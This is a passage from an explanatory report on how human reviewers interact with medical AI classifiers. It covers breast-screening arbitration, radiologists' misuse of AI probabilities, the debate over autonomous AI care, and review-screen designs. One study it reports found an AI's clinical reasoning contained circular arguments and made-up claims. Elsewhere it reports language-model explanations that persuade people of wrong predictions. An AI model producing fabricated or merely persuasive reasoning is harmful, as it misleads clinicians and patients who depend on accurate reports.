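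*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) had follow-up long enough to count the correct predictions that reviewers overrode. The study used mammograms of 50,000 women from two NHS screening centres in London, with records of who was diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. After exclusions, mostly of women whose images the AI tool could not process, the analysis covered 45,602 women, of whom 723 had cancer.

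In NHS screening, two people read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for tests. Of the two centres studied, one sends only disagreements to arbitration and the other sends every recall. The researchers kept the first reader's original decision, replaced the second reader's with that of a Google AI tool, and had 22 readers arbitrate in pairs. The pairs saw the tool's marks, the first reader's opinion and any mammograms from the previous screening round. They also arbitrated the cases that needed it under the original two human readers, for a total of 8,732 arbitrations.

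The tool had recalled 3,124 healthy women, and the arbitrators correctly overruled 2,307 of these recalls, or 74%. They also overruled 93 recalls of women who had cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, another 28 were found between screening rounds, and 52 were found at the next round three years later.

Arbitration therefore removed about 25 false alarms for each correct recall it lost. If both kinds of error count equally, the overrides were a large improvement, but if a missed cancer does more than about 25 times as much harm as a needless recall, they did more harm than good. The table compares the results with what the tool would have done alone, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

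| | Women with cancer recalled (of 723) | Healthy women recalled (of 44,879) |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool alone | About 440 | 3,124 |
| AI tool and one reader, after arbitration | 356 | About 1,400 |
| Two readers, after arbitration | 347 | About 1,600 |

The arbitrators overruled only about 4% of the tool's correct recalls when the original screening had also found the cancer. But the tool also recalled about 105 women whose cancer was diagnosed later, and the arbitrators overruled 80 of those recalls (76%). They overruled almost the same share of false alarms (74%), so they showed no ability to tell the tool's early detections from its mistakes.

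As a result, most of the tool's advantage disappeared. Before arbitration, the tool or the first reader had flagged 124 of the 371 later cancers, compared with 51 for the two human readers. After arbitration, the numbers fell to 31 and 21. A companion study of the same tool, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimated that using it as the second reader would raise cancer detection by 18% to 20% before arbitration. In the arbitration study, the final rates were 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with the tool and 7.6 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A hospital that bought the tool because of its performance before arbitration would probably see less improvement than it expected.

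However, the figure of 93 overstates how many correct predictions the arbitrators rejected. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of these women, and in 36 of them the tool had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who saw healthy tissue at the mark had judged the mark correctly, even though the woman had cancer. Further tests might still have found the cancer, but nobody knows how often.

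The arbitrators also had reasons for their decisions. Three quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram, which the tool doesn't analyse, and in about two thirds of those cases the arbitrators said the earlier images had changed their decision. An area that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless. These cases also had more than twice as many false marks as the average cancer case, which may have made the correct marks less credible. Of all arbitrated cases, 93% were negative, so the arbitrators had good reason to expect that any given recall was a mistake.

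On the main question, replacing the second reader with the tool was no worse than using two people, and it cut the estimated reading time by 40%. This is a respectable result for a health service short of radiologists, but it doesn't include the earlier detection that the tool's own predictions seemed to offer.

Giving reviewers less power to undo correct predictions can help protect them. Warren and colleagues suggest sending cases straight to recall when the tool is very confident. Another option is to add the tool's alarms to normal screening instead of replacing a reader. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI tool flagged 1,345 cases for an additional human read, which led to 55 recalls and the discovery of 11 more cancers. A reader who wrongly dismisses such a flag leaves the woman no worse off than she would have been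 without the tool. These figures don't show what share of the cancers in flagged cases the readers caught, because some of the 1,290 women who were not recalled may also have had cancer.

### A Swedish trial in which AI support found more cancers

A large Swedish trial had a better result. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, the software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read the low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

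| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Specificity was the same in both groups, so the higher sensitivity did not come from recalling women more freely. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance (95% confidence interval, 35% fewer to 18% more), but the trial achieved its main aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. According to ecancer, an earlier analysis found that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

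These sensitivities look much higher than the 49% in the NHS study mainly because the NHS study counted cancers found at the next screening round as misses and the Swedish study did not.

The two studies also used the AI differently. In the NHS study, its classification counted as one vote, which arbitrators could overrule. In the Swedish trial, it determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, so radiologists focused on the women most likely to have cancer. This may have reduced the low-prevalence effect, because a radiologist who knows that a mammogram is high-risk has reason to expect cancer. But the trial tested the whole procedure at once, so it can't separate the benefit of the risk scores from that of the marks.

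The trial is strong evidence that radiologists with this kind of support do better than radiologists without it. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's predictions or how many correct ones they dismissed.

### Why accurate predictions may not help

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give an explanation for why people can fail to benefit from a classifier that outperforms them. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, with either an AI's probability for each finding, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. For each finding, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

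The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their probability estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when its predicted probability of a finding was close to zero, or when they had been uncertain themselves. They did worse with it when its predicted probability was intermediate, or when they had been confident that there was nothing there.

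To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence by Bayes' rule. In its odds form, the rule is

odds after seeing the AI = own odds × likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction

The likelihood ratio is how much more often the AI would give this prediction if the finding were present than if it were absent. The radiologist has to work it out for X-rays that look like the one on the screen, because the AI's prediction is based on the same image. If the AI is responding to a shadow the radiologist has already taken into account, its prediction adds little.

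In an invented example, 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the probability of the finding at 25%, which is odds of 1 to 3. The AI puts it at 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI as a separate source of evidence would count this strongly in favour of the finding, because 30% is well above the 10% base rate. The likelihood ratio is the AI's odds divided by the base-rate odds, or (0.30/0.70) / (0.10/0.90) = 3.86. But the right answer depends on how the AI behaves on X-rays like this one.

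| What the AI's 30% adds to the radiologist's own evidence | Likelihood ratio | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence, unrelated to what the radiologist saw | 3.86 | 56% |
| Nothing, because the AI responded to the same shadow | 1 | 25% |
| Evidence against, because the AI gives such a low score half as often when a shadow like this is the real thing | 0.5 | 14% |

In the last row, the radiologist should lower their probability after seeing the AI's prediction. Someone who assumes independence will raise it instead. Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake signal dependence neglect and estimate that it would push a radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of the assessments.

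The radiologists also gave the AI's evidence too little weight. The researchers fitted the formula

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

where b and d would both be 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. The version that fitted best assumed that the radiologists treated the AI as independent, and it put b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. In the example, those weights give a final probability of about 35%. This is much less than the 56% that full weight would produce, but it is still a move in the wrong direction if the correct answer is 14%. It could also change the decision. The median radiologist in the experiment treated a false positive as half as bad as a miss, which means recommending follow-up whenever the probability is above a third.

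The low value of b is compatible with the evidence of automation bias in earlier sections, because a person can give a good classifier too little weight overall and still abandon a correct judgment in some cases when the classifier disagrees. Agarwal and colleagues also show that underweighting cannot by itself make a person's decisions worse, because it only makes them move too little in the right direction. The harm comes from neglecting the overlap. Training radiologists simply to trust the AI more would therefore improve some decisions but also make the moves in the wrong direction larger.

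Accuracy in these results means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the findings had no definitive test. The main results cover only two broad findings, and the AI was an academic model published in 2019. A much better classifier would probably raise the average, although people could still misjudge how much it adds to what they already know.

### Dividing cases between people and AI

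If people can't combine the AI's evidence with their own, it may be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out who should decide each case, given the AI's score: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. They accounted for the radiologist's time as well as mistakes.

When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who could see its prediction. When it was unsure, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. Seeing the prediction also made radiologists about 4% slower. So a radiologist with the AI was rarely the best choice.

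For airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung), the AI should decide nearly all cases if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to about half, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read every case, the best division of cases results in fewer costly errors and saves about $4.90 of radiologist time per case.

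This is a form of deferral in which the reviewer doesn't see the prediction. As with every deferral rule, nobody checks the AI's confident errors. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would perform as well on a worklist of only difficult cases as they did on the mixture in the experiment. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that people's expectations about difficulty might change.

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have argued in a journal editorial for a similar separation, with clearly distinct roles for AI systems and radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). But the conclusion depends on how radiologists currently behave. If they combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction, so training that taught them to do this would change the best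 arrangement.

### The average over many experiments

The radiologists' failure to gain from the AI is not unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (g = −0.23). That would put the average combination at about the 41st percentile of results from the better of the two. Combinations tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. We would expect this from the break-even condition, because a person less accurate than the classifier will often be wrong when they overrule it.

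A December 2025 reanalysis attributes the result partly to missing feedback. In most of the experiments, participants did not learn after each case whether they had been right. The human-AI combinations did relatively better in the experiments that provided this feedback, plausibly because people who never learn the outcomes cannot learn when to trust the AI and when to overrule it. But the experiments with feedback may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that feedback caused the improvement.

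Feedback is also hard to provide where it is most needed. In breast screening, it can take three years to learn whether a reviewer was right to overrule the classifier's recommendation to recall a patient. A hospital could instead train reviewers on old cases with known outcomes, including cases where earlier reviewers wrongly overruled the classifier. It would have to choose the mix carefully, because constant feedback that nothing is wrong also seems to make people less willing to report rare errors.

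### Combining separate judgments with a formula

Replacing the arbiter with a formula, as described earlier, also avoids bad overrides. The person never sees the AI's answer, so it can't mislead them and they can't overrule it. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development did this with medical diagnoses and found that the combined judgments were more accurate than those of people or AI alone. People and AI tended to make different mistakes, so one could often make up for the other.

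The formula still has to account for how the two sets of errors overlap, just as the radiologists should have. A result by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, known as a no-free-lunch theorem for human-AI collaboration, shows what can go wrong if it doesn't. The theorem applies under these conditions:

- There are two possible classes, and the goal is to get as many cases right as possible.
- The person and the AI each give a calibrated probability for every case.
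- A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a decision, using no other information and no element of chance.

Under these conditions, unless a rule essentially always follows the same party, it will in some situations be less accurate than the *worse* of the two. In an invented example that shows why, two hospitals each have 200 cases, and each pair of probabilities occurs the same number of times at both.

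| Person's probability | AI's probability | Cases | Positives at hospital A | Positives at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 90 | 40 | 30 |

The person and the AI are perfectly calibrated at both hospitals. For example, the person gives a probability of 0.9 to 100 cases at each hospital, and 90 of them are positive. The person and the AI are each right 75% of the time on their own.

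Suppose both hospitals follow whichever party is more confident. This raises accuracy to 80% at hospital B but lowers it to 70% at hospital A, because every disagreement there turns out to be negative. Calling all disagreements negative instead raises accuracy to 80% at hospital A and lowers it to 70% at hospital B. The hospitals cannot determine from the probabilities which rule to use.

The theorem means that good calibration of both the person and the AI is not enough to make their combination safe, but it doesn't imply that combinations usually fail. The hospitals lack the true answers for cases where the person and the AI disagree, and just 20 such cases with known answers would settle the question here. The Max Planck result is consistent with the theorem because it shows that a formula worked on a particular set of cases, not that it would work on every set.

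The theorem still allows one kind of review that is always safe, in which the reviewer overrules the AI only when certain. A calibrated reviewer is never wrong when certain, so every override corrects an error. Real people are sometimes wrong when they feel certain, but the idea supports telling reviewers to correct only obvious errors when the classifier is much more accurate than they are. Reviewers then make fewer wrong overrides but also catch fewer errors.

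### The dispute over removing the physician

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published an essay arguing that AI may soon provide better care without a physician checking it. Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser; Abe Baker-Butler; Neal Khosla; and the technology investor Vinod Khosla. The opening appears on the website of Vinod Khosla's company, Khosla Ventures, as *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* It states that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. The authors expect the gap to grow as AI improves and physicians lose skills by relying on it.

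They argue that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, so having humans correct the AI's errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". The pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis supports this. The BMJ comment *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) also supports it, noting that AI systems can do better at complex medical reasoning than people who have access to those same systems, though it adds that such studies don't reflect the full breadth of clinical practice.

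Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the essay criticises, gave the most substantial direct reply. In the book, he predicts that the best care will come from physicians aided by AI. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) accepts that AI will eventually be able to accurately summarise the problem in a messy real case, which many physicians had expected to remain a human skill. But he objects that the essay neglects much of what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and he argues that patients will probably still value that work as AI improves.

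Two other physicians, Parsons and Rodman, make a related argument in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they believe clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because AI cannot accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that for now "physicians have to be in the loop".

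These are serious reasons to keep physicians involved, but they don't show that physicians catch more errors than they introduce. A hospital could accept all these reasons and still decide that a physician shouldn't overrule a particular classifier. A physician can explain a result, discuss what the patient wants and take responsibility for the treatment without having the final say on whether a scan shows a bleed.

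The essay's argument overlooks that an AI can be better on average but worse on an identifiable group of cases. In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI beat 78% of the radiologists, yet the best division of work still gave radiologists about half of the cases when misses were very harmful. Those radiologists mostly worked without seeing the AI's predictions, so the result supports the essay's doubts about hybrids but not its conclusion that AI should work alone.

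Whether arbitration does more good than harm in the NHS data also depends on how bad each type of error is. Acting on the tool's recalls without arbitration would have brought back about 80 more women with cancer than the arbitrated system did, but also about 1,700 more healthy women. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is more than about 21 times as bad as a needless recall therefore has a case for removing the arbitrators, and should otherwise keep them.

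## Choosing what the reviewer sees, and when

When a person can overrule a classifier, the design of the review screen affects how they use that power. A designer can ask for the reviewer's own answer before showing the prediction, explain the prediction, warn that the classifier makes mistakes, or show the classifier's confidence score.

Any of these might help reviewers tell wrong predictions from right ones, or might only change how readily they reject predictions in general. For example, a warning that makes reviewers reject more predictions, both right and wrong, will look like a success in any experiment that counts only how many wrong predictions they reject.

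### Judging the case before seeing the prediction

A reviewer who has already seen the classifier's prediction of "no bleed" may search the scan less carefully, or look mainly for reasons to agree. Asking reviewers for their own answer before showing the prediction makes them examine the scan for themselves. If the classifier then disagrees, they have a reason to look again.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) provided early support for this idea in *To Trust or to Think*. In their online experiment, 199 people chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. People in these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation at once, though they still followed it too often. Participants gave the worst ratings to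 the designs that reduced overreliance most, which is a problem for anyone introducing one in a busy clinic.

The heart-sound trial described earlier found no benefit from judging before seeing the AI's prediction, and a larger experiment on skin conditions had mixed results. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 623 members of the public, who distinguished melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians, who named the condition in a photograph (*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 2025; final version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI). Everyone judged each of 12 images twice. One group judged first alone and then with the AI's prediction, while the other judged first with the prediction and then again after it was removed.

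Seeing the AI's prediction first made no measurable difference to final accuracy. The gap was about half a percentage point for the public and two points for the physicians, both well within chance. But more people seemed to defer to the AI when they saw its prediction first. Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they were wrong every time the AI was wrong. Seeing the prediction first raised the deferential share of the public by an average of 8.4 points. The largest rise among physicians was 19 points, for those who also read an explanation written by a language model.

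People can defer more to an AI without changing their overall accuracy, because deferring to one that is right about 80% of the time helps more often than it hurts. Xu and colleagues report that people who saw the AI's prediction first did worse when it was wrong. Members of the public saw ten right predictions for every two wrong ones, so a one-point gain in accuracy on the right ones would offset a five-point loss on the wrong ones. That loss matters a lot if review is meant to catch errors.

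However, the evidence of greater deference is weaker than it looks. The rise among the public was not statistically significant. The physicians were split across eight versions of the experiment, about 19 in each, so a rise of 19 points amounts to three or four people.

The measure also counts errors that physicians would have made without the AI as deference to it. Working alone, the physicians put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. At that accuracy, a physician uninfluenced by the AI would have about a three-in-four chance of misdiagnosing every one of the two or three images that the AI got wrong. The physicians' apparent resistance to bad advice is also less reassuring, because they started with few right answers that bad advice could change.

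The results on judging first may conflict partly because the experiments tested different things. For their main result, Buçinca and colleagues pooled judging first with the other two designs and compared all three with advice that came with an explanation. The heart-sound trial tested judging first alone, on a system that got steadily worse.

A first judgment also protects a reviewer only if it is right and they stick to it, and the participants in the heart-sound trial lost confidence in theirs. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms alone, then saw an AI's output and were asked why they changed their ratings. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked, but sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was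 greater trust in the AI.

Xu and colleagues recommend that reviewers judge each case before seeing the model's prediction, which is a sensible default where reviewers are good at the task unaided. The main drawback is that reviewers must answer every case twice. Even if this doesn't improve accuracy, it gives a department the record it needs to measure automation bias. A department without time to do this for every case could ask for a first judgment on a random tenth of them.

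### Showing an explanation

An explanation should let the reviewer check the classifier's reasons as well as its answer. If a tool marks a rib as a tumour, for example, a radiologist can look at the marked spot and see the mistake.

A 2024 experiment compared two kinds of explanation for an AI's advice. The 220 participating US physicians, including 132 radiologists, diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong on two of them. Some physicians saw a local explanation, which was a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the advice. Others saw a global explanation, which was a typical X-ray of the suggested condition shown beside the patient's.

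| | Correct diagnoses with local explanation | Correct diagnoses with global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped physicians benefit from correct advice, but when the advice was wrong, about three quarters of diagnoses were wrong with either kind of explanation. The small difference in the bottom row could be due to chance.

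Physicians who saw boxes agreed with the advice more quickly, whether or not it was right. They did not rate the advice as measurably more useful, so a designer who only asked reviewers for their opinions would have missed the effect. Every group saw an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind is better than a prediction alone.

Xu and colleagues did include a prediction shown with only a confidence score. The table gives the percentage-point change in the public's accuracy after they saw the AI's output.

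| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap of the areas behind the prediction | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same label | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. We would expect this if the explanations made people more willing to accept predictions without helping them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

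The language model's explanations still produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was right on 10 of the 12 images. On these figures, the explanations would improve accuracy more than the confidence score alone as long as the AI was wrong in less than about 42% of cases. Persuading lay people to follow a good classifier makes them more accurate on average, but it defeats the purpose of a reviewer, who is there to notice when the classifier is wrong.

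Physicians, by contrast, improved most with the confidence score alone and least with the language model's explanations. Zewe reports in an MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians performed best without an explanation. That may be true, but the 95% confidence interval for the 8.1-point gap includes zero, ranging from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction without an explanation to 4.4 points against it.

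### Why explanations can persuade without helping anyone verify

An explanation helps people catch errors only if it is less convincing when the prediction is wrong. Xu and colleagues had a language model explain whatever the classifier predicted. When the classifier misclassified an irregular but benign mole as a melanoma, the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry.

Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but benign moles can be asymmetric too. The explanations rarely cited features that were absent, but they often relied on features that were ambiguous or only partly present. A lay person could confirm that a mole was asymmetric and be little closer to knowing whether it was cancerous.

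A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the classifier but not what the classifier concluded. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, 94 student and qualified radiographers judged X-rays unaided, then with a heatmap, and then with the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. On X-rays with an abnormality, accuracy fell from about 66% to 58% with the heatmap, then rose to 72% with the diagnosis. When the AI was right, accuracy was 49% both with and without the heatmap.

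These low figures are a poor guide to hospital work because the AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations and most participants used a phone or a home computer. But the heatmaps clearly did not help participants check this AI.

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues. They had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 difficult cases each. Some worked alone, and the others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

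| Format of the advice | Advice right (of 20 cases) | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice |
|---|---|---|
| A short answer | 15 | +5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 13 for the first diagnosis, 16 for the whole list | +2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 | +12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The healthcare magazine article *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that radiologists shown this reasoning relied on the advice more appropriately, while the list of diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, warns that short answers and bare lists can create misplaced confidence.

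However, the step-by-step advice was right on one more case than the short answers, which could explain up to 5 points of its 7.2-point lead over them. That lead was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics. The step-by-step advice was also longer, at about 190 words instead of 63, which means much more reading for someone who reviews hundreds of cases.

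Reasoning steps can still help a reviewer in a way a heatmap can't, because an expert can check each step against the image and their own knowledge. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians rejected an AI's reasoning in 50 cases because it was circular or contained made-up claims. In 49 of these, they also did not rank its final answer first. Bad reasoning was a useful warning when physicians noticed it, but they still trusted some wrong answers and distrusted some right ones.

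*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. So the most promising explanations point to something the reviewer can check quickly and that would usually look different if the prediction were wrong. A box around a supposed fracture meets this standard fairly well, but it doesn't help the reviewer find a fracture the classifier missed.

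### Warning reviewers that the classifier makes mistakes

A warning is easy to add. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments with students and online volunteers. Participants sorted invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same nearly even mix of dark and light cells. Participants then sorted more samples without the AI.

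| Experiment | What participants learned | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the same kind of sample afterwards, without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | Same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% | 15% |
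| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Same warning, but no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, emphasising the errors seemed to work better than emphasising the accuracy in an equivalent description, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

The general warning reduced the error rate by about 13 percentage points in the second experiment but only 3 in the third, where the difference during AI use was not significant. The two experiments used the same warning and almost the same procedure. Averaged across both, the error rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. That is a worthwhile improvement for one message, but people in the third experiment still made eight times as many errors with the AI and the warning as they did without the AI.

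The warnings did not make people measurably more likely to reject correct advice. In the second experiment, for example, both groups made errors on about 6% of the similarly difficult samples where the AI was right. But in this task, participants could see the right answer for themselves. A radiologist who is unsure about a faint shadow has less evidence to judge by, and a warning might lead them to reject a correct prediction. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

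The participants in the first experiment who learned nothing about the AI's accuracy later estimated its error rate at 22%, which was closer to the real rate of 17% than either informed group's estimate. Yet they followed its wrong advice most often. People can evidently know roughly how often a classifier is wrong without knowing which predictions to doubt.

### Adding a warning for each case

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who had earlier found that AI-trained physicians followed flawed ChatGPT advice, tested a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomised 72 physicians with AI training to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without this "nudge". Each physician diagnosed six written cases, and the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three.

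The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each recommendation, based on the average confidence of three language models. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, red meant this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was higher but below 100%, and green meant it was 100%.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9), according to the trial's abstract. If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. The published result combines all six cases, so it doesn't show whether physicians also rejected more of the correct advice. An orange signal on a correct recommendation could have led them to reject it, and green required complete confidence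 from all three models.

The trial also can't separate the effects of the nudge's two parts. The coloured signal was probably the more useful one because it gave a second opinion on each recommendation. Its value therefore depends on whether the three models detect the error. They may detect mistakes inserted by a researcher more easily than ChatGPT's own mistakes, especially as one of the three was GPT-5.1. If the models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician could see a green signal beside a wrong diagnosis.

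A hospital could still use the idea with a classifier, preferably by taking the second opinion from a model built on different data. The hospital should first measure how often the signal turns red on the classifier's real errors and on its correct predictions.

### Confidence scores

Reviewers can use confidence scores to decide where to spend their time if the classifier usually gives lower scores to its wrong predictions, but they may miss errors that get high scores. In the radiography experiment, the AI missed an abnormality on one X-ray with 99.3% confidence, and a reviewer who trusted that score would have had little reason to look again.

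Seeing the diagnosis and score together raised the radiographers' accuracy from 49% to 63% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, most of the loss described earlier came with the heatmap, which lowered accuracy from 62% to 59%. The diagnosis and score lowered it by only one more point. No group saw the diagnosis without a score, so the experiment can't show what the score itself contributed.

The 2024 chest X-ray experiment showed physicians a confidence score chosen at random between 65% and 94%, so the score was unrelated to whether the advice was right. It made no measurable difference to the physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses or to how useful they found the advice. But when the advice was right, radiologists did better with boxes than with typical examples only if the stated confidence was low, and other physicians did so only if it was high. A designer should therefore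 test a score on the people who will use it.

Scores are likely to be less useful to the reviewer under a deferral rule, because the cases were already chosen by score. Most of them have middling scores, which are little help in deciding which cases to examine most carefully.

### Sets of possible answers

A designer can also show reviewers the set of plausible classes that conformal prediction produces for each case. Reviewers may then consider a class they would have overlooked. The set is larger when the classifier is less certain, so reviewers can use its size to recognize difficult cases.

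*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) found that people classified images and text more accurately with prediction sets that varied in size than with fixed-size sets that included the right answer equally often. In another online experiment, Zhang et al. (2024) found that the benefit depended on the images. On easy images, people did no better with varying-size sets than with a single prediction or a fixed-length list, and sometimes did worse. The varying-size sets had some advantage on images unlike those the classifier had trained on, especially when the sets were small.

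A list can also contain the right answer without helping the reviewer choose it. GPT-4's list of five diagnoses included the right one for 16 of the 20 cases Spitzer and colleagues used, but radiologists who saw the list did not do measurably better than those working alone. Every list had five entries, so its length did not show how uncertain the model was.

Another option is to require people to choose from the set. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2024) tested this with 2,751 people and found that they were more accurate with this restriction than when they could choose outside the set. That is a good reason to consider the restriction for sorting everyday images. In safety-critical review, however, it would make the catch rate zero whenever the set leaves out the true class, which is when human intervention is most needed.

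Prediction sets are also less useful when there are only two classes. For a head scan, the useful sets are "bleed", "no bleed" and both. The first two are ordinary predictions, and the third means only that the prediction is uncertain. Sets are better suited to tasks with many classes, such as naming a skin condition. However, these experiments tested mostly lay people on everyday material, so their results may not apply to specialists.

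The table compares the options. Changes are in percentage points.

| Intervention | Effect when the model is wrong | Effect when the model is right | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the prediction | Less overreliance in an online food task, no benefit in the heart-sound trial, and possibly less deference in dermatology | Not clearly separated; no measurable change in overall accuracy in dermatology | Mixed, with few physicians in each group |
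| Box on the image instead of a typical example | No measurable difference; about a quarter of diagnoses right with either | 92.8% right instead of 85.3% | One experiment with 220 physicians and no group without an explanation |
| Heatmap without a diagnosis | Accuracy fell from 62% to 59% | No change | Weak; inaccurate AI and home screens |
| Language-model explanation instead of a confidence score alone | Public lost 21 points instead of 15; little effect on physicians | Public gained 13 points instead of 9 | Fairly good for the public, weak for physicians |
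| Step-by-step reasoning | More appropriate reliance reported | Not separated; overall accuracy 12 points higher than without advice | One experiment with 101 radiologists; the advice was also more accurate |
| Warning at the start | 3 to 16 points fewer errors than with no information | No measurable loss | Three experiments with lay people on an easy task |
| Known accuracy plus a coloured signal for each case | Not separated; overall score 7.6 points higher | Not separated | One randomised trial with 72 physicians and inserted errors |
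| Confidence score | Not isolated | Not isolated | Very weak |
| Set of possible answers | Not separated; a reviewer who must choose from the set can't correct one that omits the true class | Not separated; better overall than fixed-size sets in one experiment, but little or no benefit on easy images in another | Several online experiments, mostly on everyday material |

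## Testing reviewers with planted errors and keeping their skill

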